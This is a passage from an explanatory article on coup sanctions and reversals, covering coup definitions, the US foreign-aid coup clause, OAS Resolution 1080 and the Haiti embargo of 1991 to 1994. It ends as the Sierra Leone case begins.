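# International and regional sanctions against coups and their record of reversal

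## What counts as a coup, a sanction and a reversal

A coup d'état is an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other people inside the state to remove the sitting head of government. Since the 1980s, governments and regional organisations have promised in advance to punish coups. The United States cuts off aid under a law that dates from 1985. The African Union and the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) exclude the state from their meetings and can then impose travel bans and embargoes. ECOWAS can also send troops. The record is mixed. Haiti's officers gave up power in 1994 as an American-led force prepared to enter the country, and the elected president returned. The general who seized power in Niger in 2023 was still in power three years later, despite closed borders and a threat of invasion. Discussion has recently extended to a kind of seizure that has not happened yet,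 in which a small group uses advanced AI for work that would otherwise need many people's cooperation.

Much of the disagreement about whether such pressure works comes from people counting different things.

### Coups, self-coups and refusals to leave

Much statistical work on coups starts from the definition in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011), which is based on a comparison of 14 earlier studies. The attempt must be illegal, which excludes a general who merely advises a prime minister to resign. It must be overt, which excludes plots and rumours, since governments have reasons to invent those. It must target the chief executive, and it must come from inside the state, which excludes rebellions, mass uprisings and foreign invasions. It does not have to cause any deaths. In a clear example from July 2023, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the commander of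 Niger's presidential guard, overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum and put him under house arrest.

In a self-coup, the person breaking the law already holds office. President Pedro Castillo of Peru, for example, tried to dissolve Congress and rule by emergency decree when he faced impeachment in 2022. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, counting only rapid, illegal power grabs and excluding slow erosion. A leader may also refuse to leave office, as Yahya Jammeh did in The Gambia after losing the 2016 election. Scholars disagree on how to classify such refusals. In *Autocoups Redefined*, Zhu (2024) proposes a separate category for leaders who extend their time in office, while the Council on Foreign Relations classifies refusal to concede as a self-coup in *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a 2026 playbook for American officials.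 The Council's broader definition is more useful here because outsiders face much the same opponent in both cases, a leader who took office lawfully and can still use the state's machinery.

What a reversal would restore differs from case to case. In Niger, it meant reinstating the president, and in The Gambia, it meant seating the election winner. If a self-coup like Castillo's had succeeded, reversing it would have meant restoring only a legislature and a constitution, and foreign governments would have had no rival leader to recognise.

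Seizing power and consolidating it are also separate events, sometimes years apart. A seizure may take an hour. Consolidation means gaining the obedience of the army, the administration and the treasury, and it can fail even when the seizure looked complete. Castillo announced his decree, but the vice president, key ministers, the military and the judiciary rejected it, and police arrested him within hours. In Tunisia the year before, President Kais Saied suspended parliament, met no comparable refusal, and gradually rewrote the constitution to concentrate power in the presidency. The two men issued similar orders, and the outcomes differed because of who obeyed. Outside pressure is most likely to work while officers and officials are still deciding whether to obey.

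### What other states can take away

Outside responses run roughly as follows, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | What it takes from the coup-makers |
| --- | --- |
| Condemnation | They lose the look of outside acceptance, which would help them win over undecided officers and officials. |
| Non-recognition | They lose the standing to speak, sign and borrow in the state's name. |
| Suspension | They lose the state's seat and vote in an organisation to which it still belongs. |
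| Targeted sanctions | They lose their own foreign travel and their own money and property abroad. |
| Aid cutoff | They lose funds, equipment and training that foreign governments had been giving the state. |
| Economic sanctions | They lose the trade, fuel and central-bank reserves that keep the whole country running. |
| Threat of force | They lose the confidence that they can simply wait, and so may their followers. |
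| Use of force | They lose the barracks, the broadcasting station or the capital itself. |

The ladder measures how far the punishing states are willing to go, which can differ from how much harm a sanction does. An aid cutoff can empty a poor state's budget but barely affect an oil exporter. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, personal sanctions give leverage only over people with assets in the international financial system, and coup leaders in coup-prone countries rarely have any. Broad embargoes hurt the junta (the group of officers that rules after a coup) but also everyone else, and the officers can then blame foreigners for the shortages. When Nigeria closed its border with Niger in 2023, people in Niger directed their anger at the closure. The Council reads past cases as showing that threats of force work only when backed by action, often with ground troops.

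### Four ways it can end

Restoration undoes a coup most completely. The removed leader returns to office, or the election winner whom the incumbent kept out takes office. Jean-Bertrand Aristide returned to Haiti's presidency in 1994, three years after soldiers ousted him. A handover is the next most complete outcome, in which the coup-makers give power to civilians other than the leader they removed. Mauritania's officers did this after their 2005 coup, when they held elections and barred members of the military from standing.

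Further down the scale, the coup leader holds an election and wins it. Mamady Doumbouya, who overthrew Guinea's president in 2021, won the presidency comfortably in December 2025 amid criticism of how the authorities ran the vote. Open-ended military rule is at the bottom. According to allAfrica's *Mali*, an analysis of the Sahel's three juntas, Mali is the clearest example because the authorities banned political parties in 2025 and gave the leadership a renewable five-year term without elections. In Niger, Tchiani is to remain president of the "transition" until 2030.

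Only restoration and handover count as a reversal, because only they end the coup-makers' control. An election that the coup leader wins keeps him in power, so it is not a reversal.

Whether the sanctions on Gabon succeeded depends on how a reversal is defined. In 2023 General Brice Oligui Nguema put President Ali Bongo under house arrest after the authorities had declared Bongo the winner of a disputed election. The United States restricted its aid but kept some maritime security cooperation. Nguema won the 2025 presidential election by a wide margin, and Washington lifted the restrictions. American law allows this only once the secretary of state certifies that a democratically elected government has taken office, so by that test the sanctions ended as they should. They failed if a reversal means restoring Bongo or having the coup leader hand over power, since Nguema is president. Even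 the claim that they brought about an election is weak, because a general who expects to win by a wide margin has his own reasons to hold one.

The organisations have been inconsistent about which outcome they want. African Union rules bar coup-makers from standing in the elections that end a transition, yet the Union and ECOWAS both lifted their sanctions on Guinea after the coup leader, Doumbouya, won the election.

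### The seven-day rule

Powell and Thyne code a coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. They took this threshold from earlier scholars and concede that it is "somewhat arbitrary", but it is easier to check than the main alternative, which counts a coup as successful when the conspirators install a government of their own choosing. To apply that test, a researcher would have to know what the conspirators wanted. In 2005, for example, Mauritania's officers removed the president and installed nobody of their own.

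On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought the junta's loyalists in Niger's capital for several hours before the defence ministry claimed to have regained control, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Following the rule, Powell and Thyne logged the attempt in a note dated the same day and said they would code the outcome within one week.

Under the seven-day rule, a coup that outsiders help to undo on day three counts as a failed coup, so it never appears among the successful coups that were later reversed. The 1991 coup by Soviet hardliners, who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, counts as failed. So does Burkina Faso's 2015 coup, which the American broadcaster VOA, working from the same data, lists as an attempt. Benin's 2025 coup collapsed within hours, after Nigerian air strikes on the plotters' positions. The Council on Foreign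 Relations labels it "reversed", alongside Haiti's, but under the seven-day rule it is a failed attempt.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose soldiers launch 20 coups. Outside pressure reverses four within a week and two more later, and the other 14 juntas stay in power. A researcher who counts only coups that lasted at least a week finds two reversals in 16, or about 13 per cent. Including the early reversals raises the rate to six in 20, or 30 per cent.

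Adding in all the failed coups would overcorrect, probably producing a larger error than leaving them out. Many attempts collapse because the rest of the army does not join, and outsiders play no part. The attempt in Niger this August is a particularly bad fit because the loyalists who defeated it with the support of Russia's Africa Corps were themselves defending a junta. Deciding which fast failures to include requires examining what outsiders contributed to each one.

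*Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall, 2019) counts a coup as successful only if its leaders hold power for at least a month, so a junta that falls after two weeks is a failure there but a success under Powell and Thyne's definition. Marshall and Marshall also record the ends of the Haitian junta in 1994 and the Sierra Leonean junta in 1998 as ousters by foreign forces, and the fall of Laurent Gbagbo, who refused to accept electoral defeat in Côte d'Ivoire, as an ouster by rebels. They list self-coups in a separate column, while Powell and Thyne exclude them. Compiling a list of reversals therefore requires several data files.

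Scholars also sometimes disagree on whether an event was a coup, so any percentage of coups "reversed" is only as reliable as the list used to calculate it. Powell and Thyne code the fall of Burkina Faso's president in 2014 as a successful coup, while Marshall and Marshall code it as a resignation under popular pressure. Such disagreements lead to different totals. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) covers 474 coups, successful and failed, from 1950 to 2020. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, of which 472 are realized coups, 408 are attempts and 281 are conspiracies. Codings can also change, as when the Cline Center reclassified a December 2022 case in Brazil from attempt to conspiracy.

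### Why promise a penalty in advance

Governments might prevent a coup by announcing a penalty beforehand, if plotters believe they will impose it, whereas a penalty they devise afterwards can at best help to undo the coup. Committing to a penalty in advance is called precommitment. It usually takes the form of a coup clause, a provision in a law or treaty that prescribes the penalty for future coups.

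Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a colonel values holding power at 100 and failure (prison, exile or death) at −60. He thinks his coup has an even chance. With no outside penalty, his expected gain is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20, so he goes ahead. Then suppose that other states threaten sanctions that would reduce the value of holding power by 60 if he takes it.

- If the sanctions are certain, he expects 0.5 × (100 − 60) − 0.5 × 60 = −10, and he stays in barracks.
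- If governments waive them half the time, the expected penalty shrinks to 30. He expects 0.5 × (100 − 30) − 0.5 × 60 = +5, and he moves.

The penalty on paper is the same in both cases. In general, the plotter's expected gain is *p*(*V* − *qS*) − (1 − *p*)*F*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of power, *q* the chance that governments impose sanctions, *S* the loss from sanctions and *F* the loss from failure. With the colonel's numbers, the expected gain is zero when *q* is two thirds, so he is better off not attempting the coup only if he thinks sanctions are more likely than that. A smaller penalty can also deter him if it is more certain. It has to exceed 40 if governments always impose it and 80 if they waive it half the time.

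An outside patron is a foreign state that gives coup-makers money, arms or recognition while others punish them. Its support weakens sanctions as much as a waiver does. If the patron covers half of the colonel's losses, the colonel's expected gain returns to +5 even though every sanction is in force.

The example assumes that the colonel's life is tolerable if he does nothing. An officer who expects the president to arrest him next month is choosing between two bad prospects, and −10 may be the better one. The example also takes the punishing government's resolve as given, but under real coup clauses that resolve tends to weaken. Once the coup has happened, the penalty can no longer prevent it, and imposing it means losing a base or a partner against insurgents right away. The United States avoided deciding whether Egypt's army had carried out a coup in 2013. It took 25 days to call the January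 2022 takeover in Burkina Faso a coup, and 76 days to apply its restrictions to Niger. A plotter who studied those cases would set *q* well below one.

There can be good reasons to delay, though. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that declaring a coup too early can help a shaky attempt succeed, because the declaration treats the president as already gone. Sanctions that stay in place whatever the junta does also give it no reason to leave. To both deter coups and reverse them, states need to make their threat to impose sanctions and their promise to lift them credible.

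### Restoring the leader or shaping the transition

A government's conditions for lifting sanctions depend on its aim. The Council's 2026 playbook lists four approaches: monitor, transform, restore and contain. Monitoring means waiting and watching, as Washington did during the Wagner mutiny in Russia in 2023. Transforming means using the upheaval to promote a new political order, as in Sudan in 2019. Restoring and containing matter most for sanctions.

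Restoring means rejecting the change of leadership and working to return the ousted leader to power. The Council gives Haiti, The Gambia and Benin as examples. The approach assumes that the coup-makers have not yet consolidated power, that the ousted leader still has support at home and that no other foreign state will intervene decisively to support the coup. It requires acting quickly and isolating the coup-makers, because negotiating with them at this stage helps to legitimise them.

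Containing a coup means accepting that the officers are in charge and bargaining over what follows: a fixed timetable, civilian control during the transition, the safety or release of the deposed leader, and a bar on the coup-makers standing for election. This usually requires conceding something to the officers. The Council's examples are Gabon and the attempts at containment in Mali and Niger.

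In the Council's scheme, a government should try restoration while the outcome is open and switch to containment once the junta has consolidated. This practical advice is drawn from cases, but it fits Haiti badly, since the junta had ruled for three years when Aristide returned. Late restoration is evidently possible with an army ready to land. The switch also gives plotters who make the colonel's calculation a reason to hold out. If they learn that foreign governments will move on to discussing timetables after the first weeks, their obvious plan is to last that long.

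## From 1985: the United States law that cuts off aid after a coup

The American coup clause began as a condition that Congress placed on El Salvador's aid for fiscal year 1985, when members worried about a possible coup there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2023). A year later, Congress extended the rule to every country that receives American aid. The rule is now Section 7008 of the yearly act that funds foreign aid. Because that act covers a single year's money, Congress has to renew the clause every year or carry it over in a stopgap funding law. Congress has changed the wording several times.

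### What the words cover

The current text stops aid to a country's government once the "duly elected head of government" has been deposed by a "military coup d'etat or decree" or by a "coup d'etat or decree in which the military plays a decisive role". Officials can argue over almost every phrase.

Congress never defined "duly elected". The phrase clearly excludes coups against a monarch or an earlier junta. It also allows the State Department to question whether an elected leader still qualifies. In 2010 the department noted that Niger's president, whom the army had just ousted, had extended his rule outside the law, which suggested that he no longer counted as duly elected.

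The word "deposed" narrows the clause further, because a leader who carries out a self-coup stays in office. Section 7008 therefore did not apply to Kais Saied when he suspended Tunisia's parliament in 2021. The United States and European governments later tied parts of their aid to Tunisia to governance and rights as a matter of policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025), an update of the earlier briefing, lists as an open question whether Congress should extend the law to civilian leaders who bypass term limits.

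The term "military coup" does not clearly cover cases in which legislators or judges help remove the president. The "decisive role" wording covers these cases if the soldiers' actions decided the outcome, but Congress gave no test for that either.

How much a junta loses depends on what counts as "assistance to the government". The clause applies to four parts of the aid budget: bilateral economic aid, security assistance, contributions through multilateral bodies, and export and investment support. Of this aid, it stops only what the host government runs or benefits from. A charity can keep running a clinic with American money, and officials can redesign a programme to bypass the ministries. The clause does not mention the Defense Department's budget, but the department cannot use its main authority to train and equip foreign forces for aid that another law prohibits, so those programmes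 generally stop too.

Congress has exempted a good deal more:

- programmes that support elections, public participation or a democratic transition;
- humanitarian aid, some health aid, education, environmental work and debt restructuring;
- counternarcotics, law enforcement and antiterrorism help for internal security forces;
- an account for Europe, Eurasia and Central Asia, and certain aid to named countries, among them Egypt, Myanmar, Sudan and Syria;
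- aid that the president determines to be necessary for national security, once he has notified Congress.

Only the first of these exemptions is in Section 7008 itself. The others come from provisions that make money available "notwithstanding" such restrictions. With these exemptions, the aid a junta usually loses is military. The loss therefore falls mainly on the institution that carried out the coup, but officers can make up much of it by finding another supplier of arms and training.

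### Deciding that a coup has happened

The State Department decides whether a coup has occurred, but the law sets no deadline or required form for the decision, and the department can decline to make one. The Congressional Research Service gives seven examples in which the United States did not invoke the law.

| Case | How American officials described it | What happened to aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
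| Honduras, 2009 | A "coup d'état" but not a "military coup" | Washington suspended aid as a matter of policy. |
| Niger, 2010 | The ousted president had extended his own rule | Washington suspended aid as a matter of policy. |
| Egypt, 2013 | No decision either way | Washington paused some military cooperation; Congress then exempted aid to Egypt, with conditions. |
| Burkina Faso, 2014 | A "popular uprising" | The clause stopped nothing. |
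| Zimbabwe, 2017 | Not as a coup | Other laws already barred the aid that the clause could have stopped. |
| Algeria, 2019 | No public comment on whether it was a coup | The clause stopped nothing. |
| Chad, 2021 | Not as a coup | The clause stopped nothing. |

In Honduras, soldiers arrested the elected president in June 2009 and forced him into exile. The State Department called the facts "complex" because the legislature and the courts had endorsed the army's action. On that reading, plotters who had the courts' support could avoid triggering the clause. The Honduran government lost aid anyway, but US officials could restart programmes when they chose, without certifying anything to Congress. Congress later changed the clause's title from "military coups" to "coups d'état".

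The US treatment of Egypt is harder to defend under the wording of the statute. In July 2013 the army deposed an elected president, Mohamed Morsi, suspended the constitution and installed an interim president. The State Department issued no determination on whether this was a coup, which the Council on Foreign Relations attributes to a wish to preserve the wider security relationship. From fiscal year 2014, Congress helped set aside its own automatic rule by making money available for Egypt "notwithstanding" other laws.

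The State Department did eventually apply the law to Niger. Soon after the coup on 26 July 2023, Washington paused some aid while it tried to negotiate with the officers. On 10 October it formally determined that a coup had taken place. Responsible Statecraft's *US finally recognizes coup in Niger. Now what?* reported that this suspended about $200 million in military and development aid but spared humanitarian, food and health programmes.

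US officials handled Gabon in much the same way. Soldiers seized power there in August 2023, and on 26 September Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced a pause in some aid programmes, according to Reuters' *US pauses some foreign assistance programs for Gabon after coup* (2023). The Hill's *US suspends aid to Gabon after military takeover* reported that he called the pause an interim measure while officials reviewed the circumstances. Formal restrictions followed in October.

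### Too early or too late

Section 7008 applies once a leader "is deposed", so invoking it too early can help a shaky coup succeed. But the Council on Foreign Relations also warns that a late finding that a coup has occurred, or no finding at all, can signal acceptance and weaken the norm against coups.

The Council suggests that within three days of a coup, officials list the aid that the law might affect. By the end of the first week they would consult Congress and draft a memo for the secretary of state, and between day 7 and day 30 they would announce how Section 7008 applies. Washington's announcement on Burkina Faso in 2022 fit that schedule, coming after 25 days, but its announcement on Niger took 76 days.

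The dilemma is more about declaring that the president has fallen than about withholding money, since a government can pause aid on the first day without making that declaration. An early pause shows the officers what they stand to lose and leaves open the possibility of restoring the president. Its weakness is that the officers know the officials who ordered it can end it just as easily.

### How the restrictions end

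Once Washington has invoked the clause, full aid can resume only when the secretary of state has certified to Congress that a democratically elected government is in place. The Congressional Research Service's two briefings list five countries where this happened:

| Country | Coup | Restrictions lifted after elections in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiji | 2006 | 2014 |
| Madagascar | 2009 | 2014 |
| Guinea-Bissau | 2012 | 2014 |
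| Thailand | 2014 | 2019 |
| Gabon | 2023 | 2025 |

The law does not require the return of the ousted leader, and a handover to unelected civilians does not satisfy it. Washington has restricted aid to Sudan since the 1989 coup. When the generals accepted a transitional arrangement with civilian groups in 2019, there was no elected government to certify, so Congress had to pass separate legislation to allow certain kinds of aid. Gabon's coup leader, however, satisfied the law by winning an election. An officer who compared the two cases could reasonably conclude that holding a vote he expects to win is a better way to restore aid than sharing power with civilians.

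In fiscal year 2023 Congress added a waiver to "improve consistency and transparency". The secretary may now exempt individual programmes by certifying that this serves the national security interest, but must consult and notify the appropriations committees before the money is spent. Congress presumably reasoned that officials would have less reason to avoid the word "coup" if they could keep funding a valuable programme.

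The State Department first used the waiver in 2024, for maritime security assistance to Gabon, and the official notice appeared on 10 September. Little evidence suggests that the waiver has made decisions faster. The finding on Burkina Faso, made before the waiver existed, took a third as long as the finding on Niger, made afterward. But two cases are too few to settle the question, especially since the United States had troops to protect in Niger.

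### Automatic cutoff or discretion

The main argument for an automatic cutoff is that it commits officials in advance, since plotters discount a penalty that officials can decline to impose. An automatic rule would also treat similar cases the same way. In March 2009 the United States suspended non-humanitarian aid to Madagascar after a coup, as Wood (2009) confirmed for the State Department in *POLICY STATEMENT*. Three months later, the United States was arguing that events in Honduras did not amount to a military coup.

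Washington has applied the clause more consistently than the list of refusals suggests. It invoked the clause after coups in Mali, Myanmar, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023. Chad is the only refusal from those years among the Congressional Research Service's examples. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Dubious Turn in the Sahel* also finds that the Biden administration largely kept to the ban in that region. Coups continued despite this greater consistency, but it may have discouraged others, which would not appear in a list of coups that took place. According to the Council's playbook, researchers credit coup restrictions with periods of reduced coup activity.

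Defenders of discretion argue first that the United States needs the officers who control the country for access to bases, overflight and intelligence sharing, and that Russia or China may offer those officers help without conditions. I think the defenders' better argument is that a government that wants to move a junta gradually towards civilian rule has to be able to restore aid gradually. Section 7008 withholds the restricted aid until an elected government takes office, unless the secretary grants a waiver. The Council favours incremental rewards for progress towards civilian rule, though it concedes that they have had mixed results with recent coups.

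The Congressional Research Service sets out several possible reforms. Congress could set a deadline for the decision, give itself or an independent body a role in it, or make the clause permanent law, as a Senate bill proposed in the 2023–24 Congress. A deadline combined with the existing waiver looks the most promising. Officials would have to state within, say, 30 days whether the clause applied, and could then argue openly for keeping a particular programme. This combination would not have changed much in Egypt, where Congress itself wanted the aid to continue.

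### The law in 2026

The fiscal 2026 aid bill, which the House passed in January 2026, kept the wording of Section 7008 unchanged. It became law on 3 February as part of a larger spending package, according to the ONE Campaign's *Summary of FY26 NSRP Appropriations Congressional Requirements*. The House bill for fiscal 2027, *H.R. 8595*, repeats the prohibition and was still pending in May 2026.

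The Council's 2026 playbook lists five countries under restriction: Sudan (since 1989), Mali (2020), Myanmar (2021), Burkina Faso (2022) and Niger (2023). Guinea's position is unclear. The Congressional Research Service still counted it as restricted in September 2025, but the Council leaves it out. Washington publicly congratulated Mamady Doumbouya on his election that December, which could be grounds for a certification, but the Council does not mention one. The law provides no other way to lift the restrictions as a whole.

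Two recent takeovers, in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, are also missing from the Council's list. International IDEA's *Madagascar* (2025) records that Colonel Michael Randrianirina announced on 14 October 2025 that his army unit had taken power, immediately after the National Assembly voted to impeach the president. The State Department urged all parties to seek a peaceful solution in line with the constitutional order, according to News Central's *US Urges Madagascar to Uphold Constitutional Order*. The "decisive role" wording seems designed to cover cases like this, which involve both legislators and soldiers. In Guinea-Bissau, soldiers seized power in November 2025.

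In March 2026 Semafor's *Debatable* reported that Washington had removed sanctions on Malian junta officials and was rebuilding ties with military governments. The aid restriction on Mali is harder to remove, because the secretary would have to certify an elected government, which Mali does not have, or justify waivers one programme at a time. The clause therefore mainly limits the administration's own effort to restore normal relations.

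The aid cuts since 2025 have weakened the threat of losing aid, because a coup can cost a government only the aid it would otherwise have received. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country is due $100 million of the kind of aid that Section 7008 covers, and its officers see a 40 per cent chance that Washington will cancel all of it whether or not they stage a coup. They would then expect a coup to cost $60 million rather than $100 million, even if they were certain that the State Department would apply the law.

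In 2025 the administration dismantled the U.S. Agency for International Development, which, with the State Department, had run most of the aid to which the clause applies. The cuts weaken the threat of suspension less than their size suggests, because the clause never covered humanitarian aid or much of the health aid. Cuts to development aid for governments, which was part of the aid suspended to Niger, weaken the threat more.

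Congress has resisted some of the cutbacks. USGLC's *Congress Reaches Agreement on FY26 International Affairs Spending* (2026), from a group that lobbies for such spending, welcomed the fiscal 2026 agreement for rejecting major cuts to diplomacy. But appropriated money does not always reach the recipient. The explanatory statement to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2026* requires quarterly reports on money committed under contracts and grants that the government later terminated. When a country has lost such awards without a coup, its finance minister has less reason to warn the generals that a coup would end its aid.

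## 1991 to 1998: ousted presidents restored in Haiti and Sierra Leone

In June 1991 the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body for the Americas, adopted Resolution 1080, a collective promise that was broader but much vaguer than the American aid law, which commits one government to one penalty.

The OAS's *AG/RES. 1080 (XXI-O/91)* (1991) requires the secretary general to call an immediate meeting of the organisation's Permanent Council after any "sudden or irregular interruption" of democratic government in a member state. The foreign ministers or the General Assembly must then meet within ten days, and may take whatever decisions they think appropriate. Unlike the American law, the resolution covers self-coups, because a president who closes parliament also interrupts the democratic process. But it prescribes no penalty, so plotters could not know in advance what the ministers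 would decide. The OAS recalled this mechanism a decade later in the preamble to its Inter-American Democratic Charter.

The OAS procedure faced its first test within four months, when Haitian soldiers overthrew Jean-Bertrand Aristide on 30 September 1991. Aristide, a Catholic priest, had won about two thirds of the vote in what was widely seen as Haiti's first free election. The Permanent Council met that day, and within three days the ministers adopted their first resolution, *Appui au gouvernement democratique d'Haiti* (1991). They demanded Aristide's reinstatement and soon added a trade embargo. The procedure worked as designed, but Aristide was still in exile three years later.

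### Haiti's leaking embargo

Corten and Andreu (1994), in *Haiti, the Dominican Republic and the United States*, count six versions of the embargo and take the number as evidence that traders ignored the earlier ones. The main steps, most of them from the Congressional Research Service's *Haiti* (1995), were these:

| Date | New measure | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1991 | The OAS calls on its members to stop trading with Haiti. | The European Community does not join. |
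| May 1992 | The OAS asks members to close their ports to ships that break the embargo. | Ships change owners, names and flags. |
| June 1993 | The United Nations (UN) imposes a worldwide oil and arms embargo; Washington freezes the leaders' assets. | The UN suspends its embargo in August. |
| October 1993 | The UN reimposes the embargo and warships patrol the coast. | Fuel comes overland from the Dominican Republic. |
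| May 1994 | The UN bans almost all trade and bars about 600 officers, supporters and relatives from travelling. | Smuggling continues by land and sea. |

Oil mattered most, because Haiti's army and its wealthy backers could not do without it. Yet the Los Angeles Times' *In Haiti, Slipping Through Embargo's Net* (1992) reported that a large tanker had unloaded at Port-au-Prince every four to five weeks since December 1991. One tanker, which had loaded in Curaçao, had Russian owners, a Bahamian registration and a Senegalese flag. A front company set up by Haitian businessmen had paid for its oil. Other goods came from OAS members, including Venezuela and Brazil. In February 1992 Washington exempted some assembly plants from the embargo, and importers then hid contraband under the permitted cloth.

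Under the embargo on Haiti, one importer's freight bill rose from $24,000 to $72,000 when he had to reroute a cargo through the Bahamas, and he passed the increase on to his customers. For importers like him, the embargo worked as a tax on imports, which poorer Haitians paid.

Enforcement in the United States was weak too. According to The Seattle Times' *Poorly Enforced Sanctions Botch U.S. Embargo Of Haiti* (1994), the U.S. government fined 136 violators a total of $540,000, or about $4,000 each. It waited more than a year after the coup to freeze the leaders' assets, and by then the Bank of Boston could find only about $5 in the accounts of Philippe Biamby, the army's chief of staff.

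### A signature at Governors Island

The Security Council voted for the oil and arms embargo on 16 June 1993, and it took effect a week later. By the end of the month the army commander, Raoul Cédras, was negotiating on Governors Island in New York, and on 3 July he signed an agreement for Aristide's return. Nobody was threatening to invade at the time, so the agreement is the best evidence in the Haitian case that sanctions alone could win concessions from the junta.

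Aristide signed 11 hours after Cédras and with visible reluctance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Haiti Rivals Sign Pact to Restore Aristide to Power* (1993). He had good reason to be reluctant, because the order of the ten steps in the *Governors Island Agreement* (1993) favoured the army. The fourth step was to suspend sanctions, as soon as a new prime minister took office. Cédras's retirement was the eighth, and Aristide's return, on 30 October, was the ninth. The officers would therefore get sanctions relief about two months before they had to give up power. The agreement left verification to the UN and the OAS and did not specify what would happen if either side defaulted.

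The new prime minister, Robert Malval, took office at the end of August, and the sanctions were suspended. In September gunmen killed Antoine Izméry, a prominent Aristide supporter. On 11 October a hostile crowd kept an American ship, the USS Harlan County, from docking in Port-au-Prince while Haitian soldiers looked on. The ship carried 200 American soldiers and 25 Canadian trainers, the start of a UN mission that the Haitian army had agreed to. About a week earlier, 18 American soldiers had died in a battle in Mogadishu. Washington did not want another fight and withdrew the ship. On 14 October gunmen killed the justice minister, Guy Malary, who was drafting a law to put the police under civilian control.

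The Congressional Research Service notes that many analysts believed the withdrawal destroyed American credibility and encouraged the junta to hold out. The UN reimposed its embargo on 18 October. Oil sanctions had pushed the general to sign a document, but he kept his post once they were suspended.

### The second embargo and the invasion

Warships now enforced the embargo. By Corten and Andreu's count, they intercepted 1,005 vessels and turned away 81. Traders responded by using the land border, and Dominican fuel deliveries rose from 2,101 barrels in 1992 to 110,925 in 1993 and 289,305 in 1994. These figures are uncertain, since American officials estimated the traffic at only 350,000 gallons a month, about a third of what the 1994 total implies.

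Time magazine reported that petrol cost $2 a gallon on the Dominican side of the border and $7 in Haiti. At that margin, even the lower estimate of 350,000 gallons a month was worth $1.75 million before costs. The two countries' armies collaborated in the trade, so the embargo became a source of income for the officers it was supposed to remove.

Closing the border required the help of the Dominican president, Joaquín Balaguer, who thought the embargo inhuman. He began to enforce it on 25 May 1994, nine days after an election that he claimed to have won but many observers considered fraudulent. Some suspected that the United States had agreed to overlook the fraud in return, but both governments denied this. Smuggling continued by sea, and a foreign resident told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that ships were unloading fuel "in plain sight" of American helicopters.

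When the Security Council imposed the near-total embargo in May 1994, it gave Cédras, Biamby and the Port-au-Prince police chief, Michel François, 15 days to step down. They ignored the deadline, and in July the regime expelled the international human rights monitors. On 31 July the Council adopted Resolution 940, which authorised a multinational force to use "all necessary means" to remove the military leaders and bring Aristide back, but the generals stayed for another seven weeks.

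On 15 September President Bill Clinton told the generals on television to leave or be forced out. He then sent former president Jimmy Carter, Senator Sam Nunn and General Colin Powell to negotiate. Late on 18 September the generals agreed to go, once they heard that Clinton had ordered the invasion and that American aircraft were on their way.

Under the agreement's lenient terms, "certain military officers" would take "early and honorable retirement" when parliament passed an amnesty, or by 15 October at the latest. The text refers to Resolution 940 but names neither Cédras nor Aristide. American troops landed unopposed the day after the agreement, and almost 20,000 were in Haiti by the end of the month. The United States flew Cédras and Biamby to Panama and released the leaders' frozen assets. Aristide returned on 15 October 1994, with about 16 months of his five-year term left.

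### What the embargo cost Haitians

Income per head in Haiti fell by $120, or 30 per cent, during the three years of sanctions (Garfield, 1999, *The Impact of Economic Sanctions on Health and Well-being*). Humanitarian aid worth about $35 a head offset less than a third of this loss. Employment in the assembly plants, which made clothes, toys and sports goods for export, fell by 80 per cent. Staple foods cost five times as much in 1993 as in 1991.

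For *The impact of economic sanctions on health and human rights in Haiti*, Gibbons and Garfield (1999) combined health records and surveys with interviews. Barry's summary of their study, in *The economic embargo against Haiti increased morbidity and mortality of Haitians*, reports that acute malnutrition among children under five rose from 3.4 per cent in 1990 to 7.8 per cent in 1994–95, and that the share of children with complete immunisation fell from 40 to 12 per cent between 1991 and 1993.

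The number of deaths is much less certain. In November 1993 newspapers reported a Harvard study under headlines such as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Embargo on Haiti Is Killing 1,000 Children a Month, Study Says*. The White House disputed the study (The Harvard Crimson, 1993), and two of the researchers objected that they had not blamed sanctions for all the harm.

A survey taken after the crisis found that infant mortality fell from 101 to 74 deaths per 1,000 between 1987 and 1994, while mortality among children aged one to four rose from 56 to 61 per 1,000. Garfield converts the rise into 4,400 extra deaths a year, which looks too high. Such surveys normally measure a child's chance of dying at any time in the four years between the first and fifth birthdays. If this one did, the rise amounts to about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

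Many of the deaths came from a measles epidemic that began in June 1991, before the coup, so lost trade was not the only cause. Health officials and charities debated whether to run a vaccination campaign under the junta. Aristide's supporters argued that the army would endanger crowds at health posts and that working through the state would lend the regime legitimacy. Children stayed unvaccinated partly because of the wider policy of isolating the regime.

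Governments stuck with the embargo for so long partly because Haitians paid for most of it, whereas foreign taxpayers would pay for an invasion. Garfield puts the cost of the military intervention at $2 billion in one passage and $8 billion in another. By 1994, Haitians were losing $120 each a year, or roughly $840 million across a population of seven million, though the junta's misrule accounts for some of that loss.

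### Sierra Leone: a president restored in the middle of a war

Sierra Leone had been fighting the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), a rebel movement, since 1991. Voters elected Ahmad Tejan Kabbah president in 1996. On 25 May 1997 junior soldiers freed Major Johnny Paul Koroma from prison, made him head of a junta and invited the rebels to join it. Kabbah fled to neighbouring Guinea.

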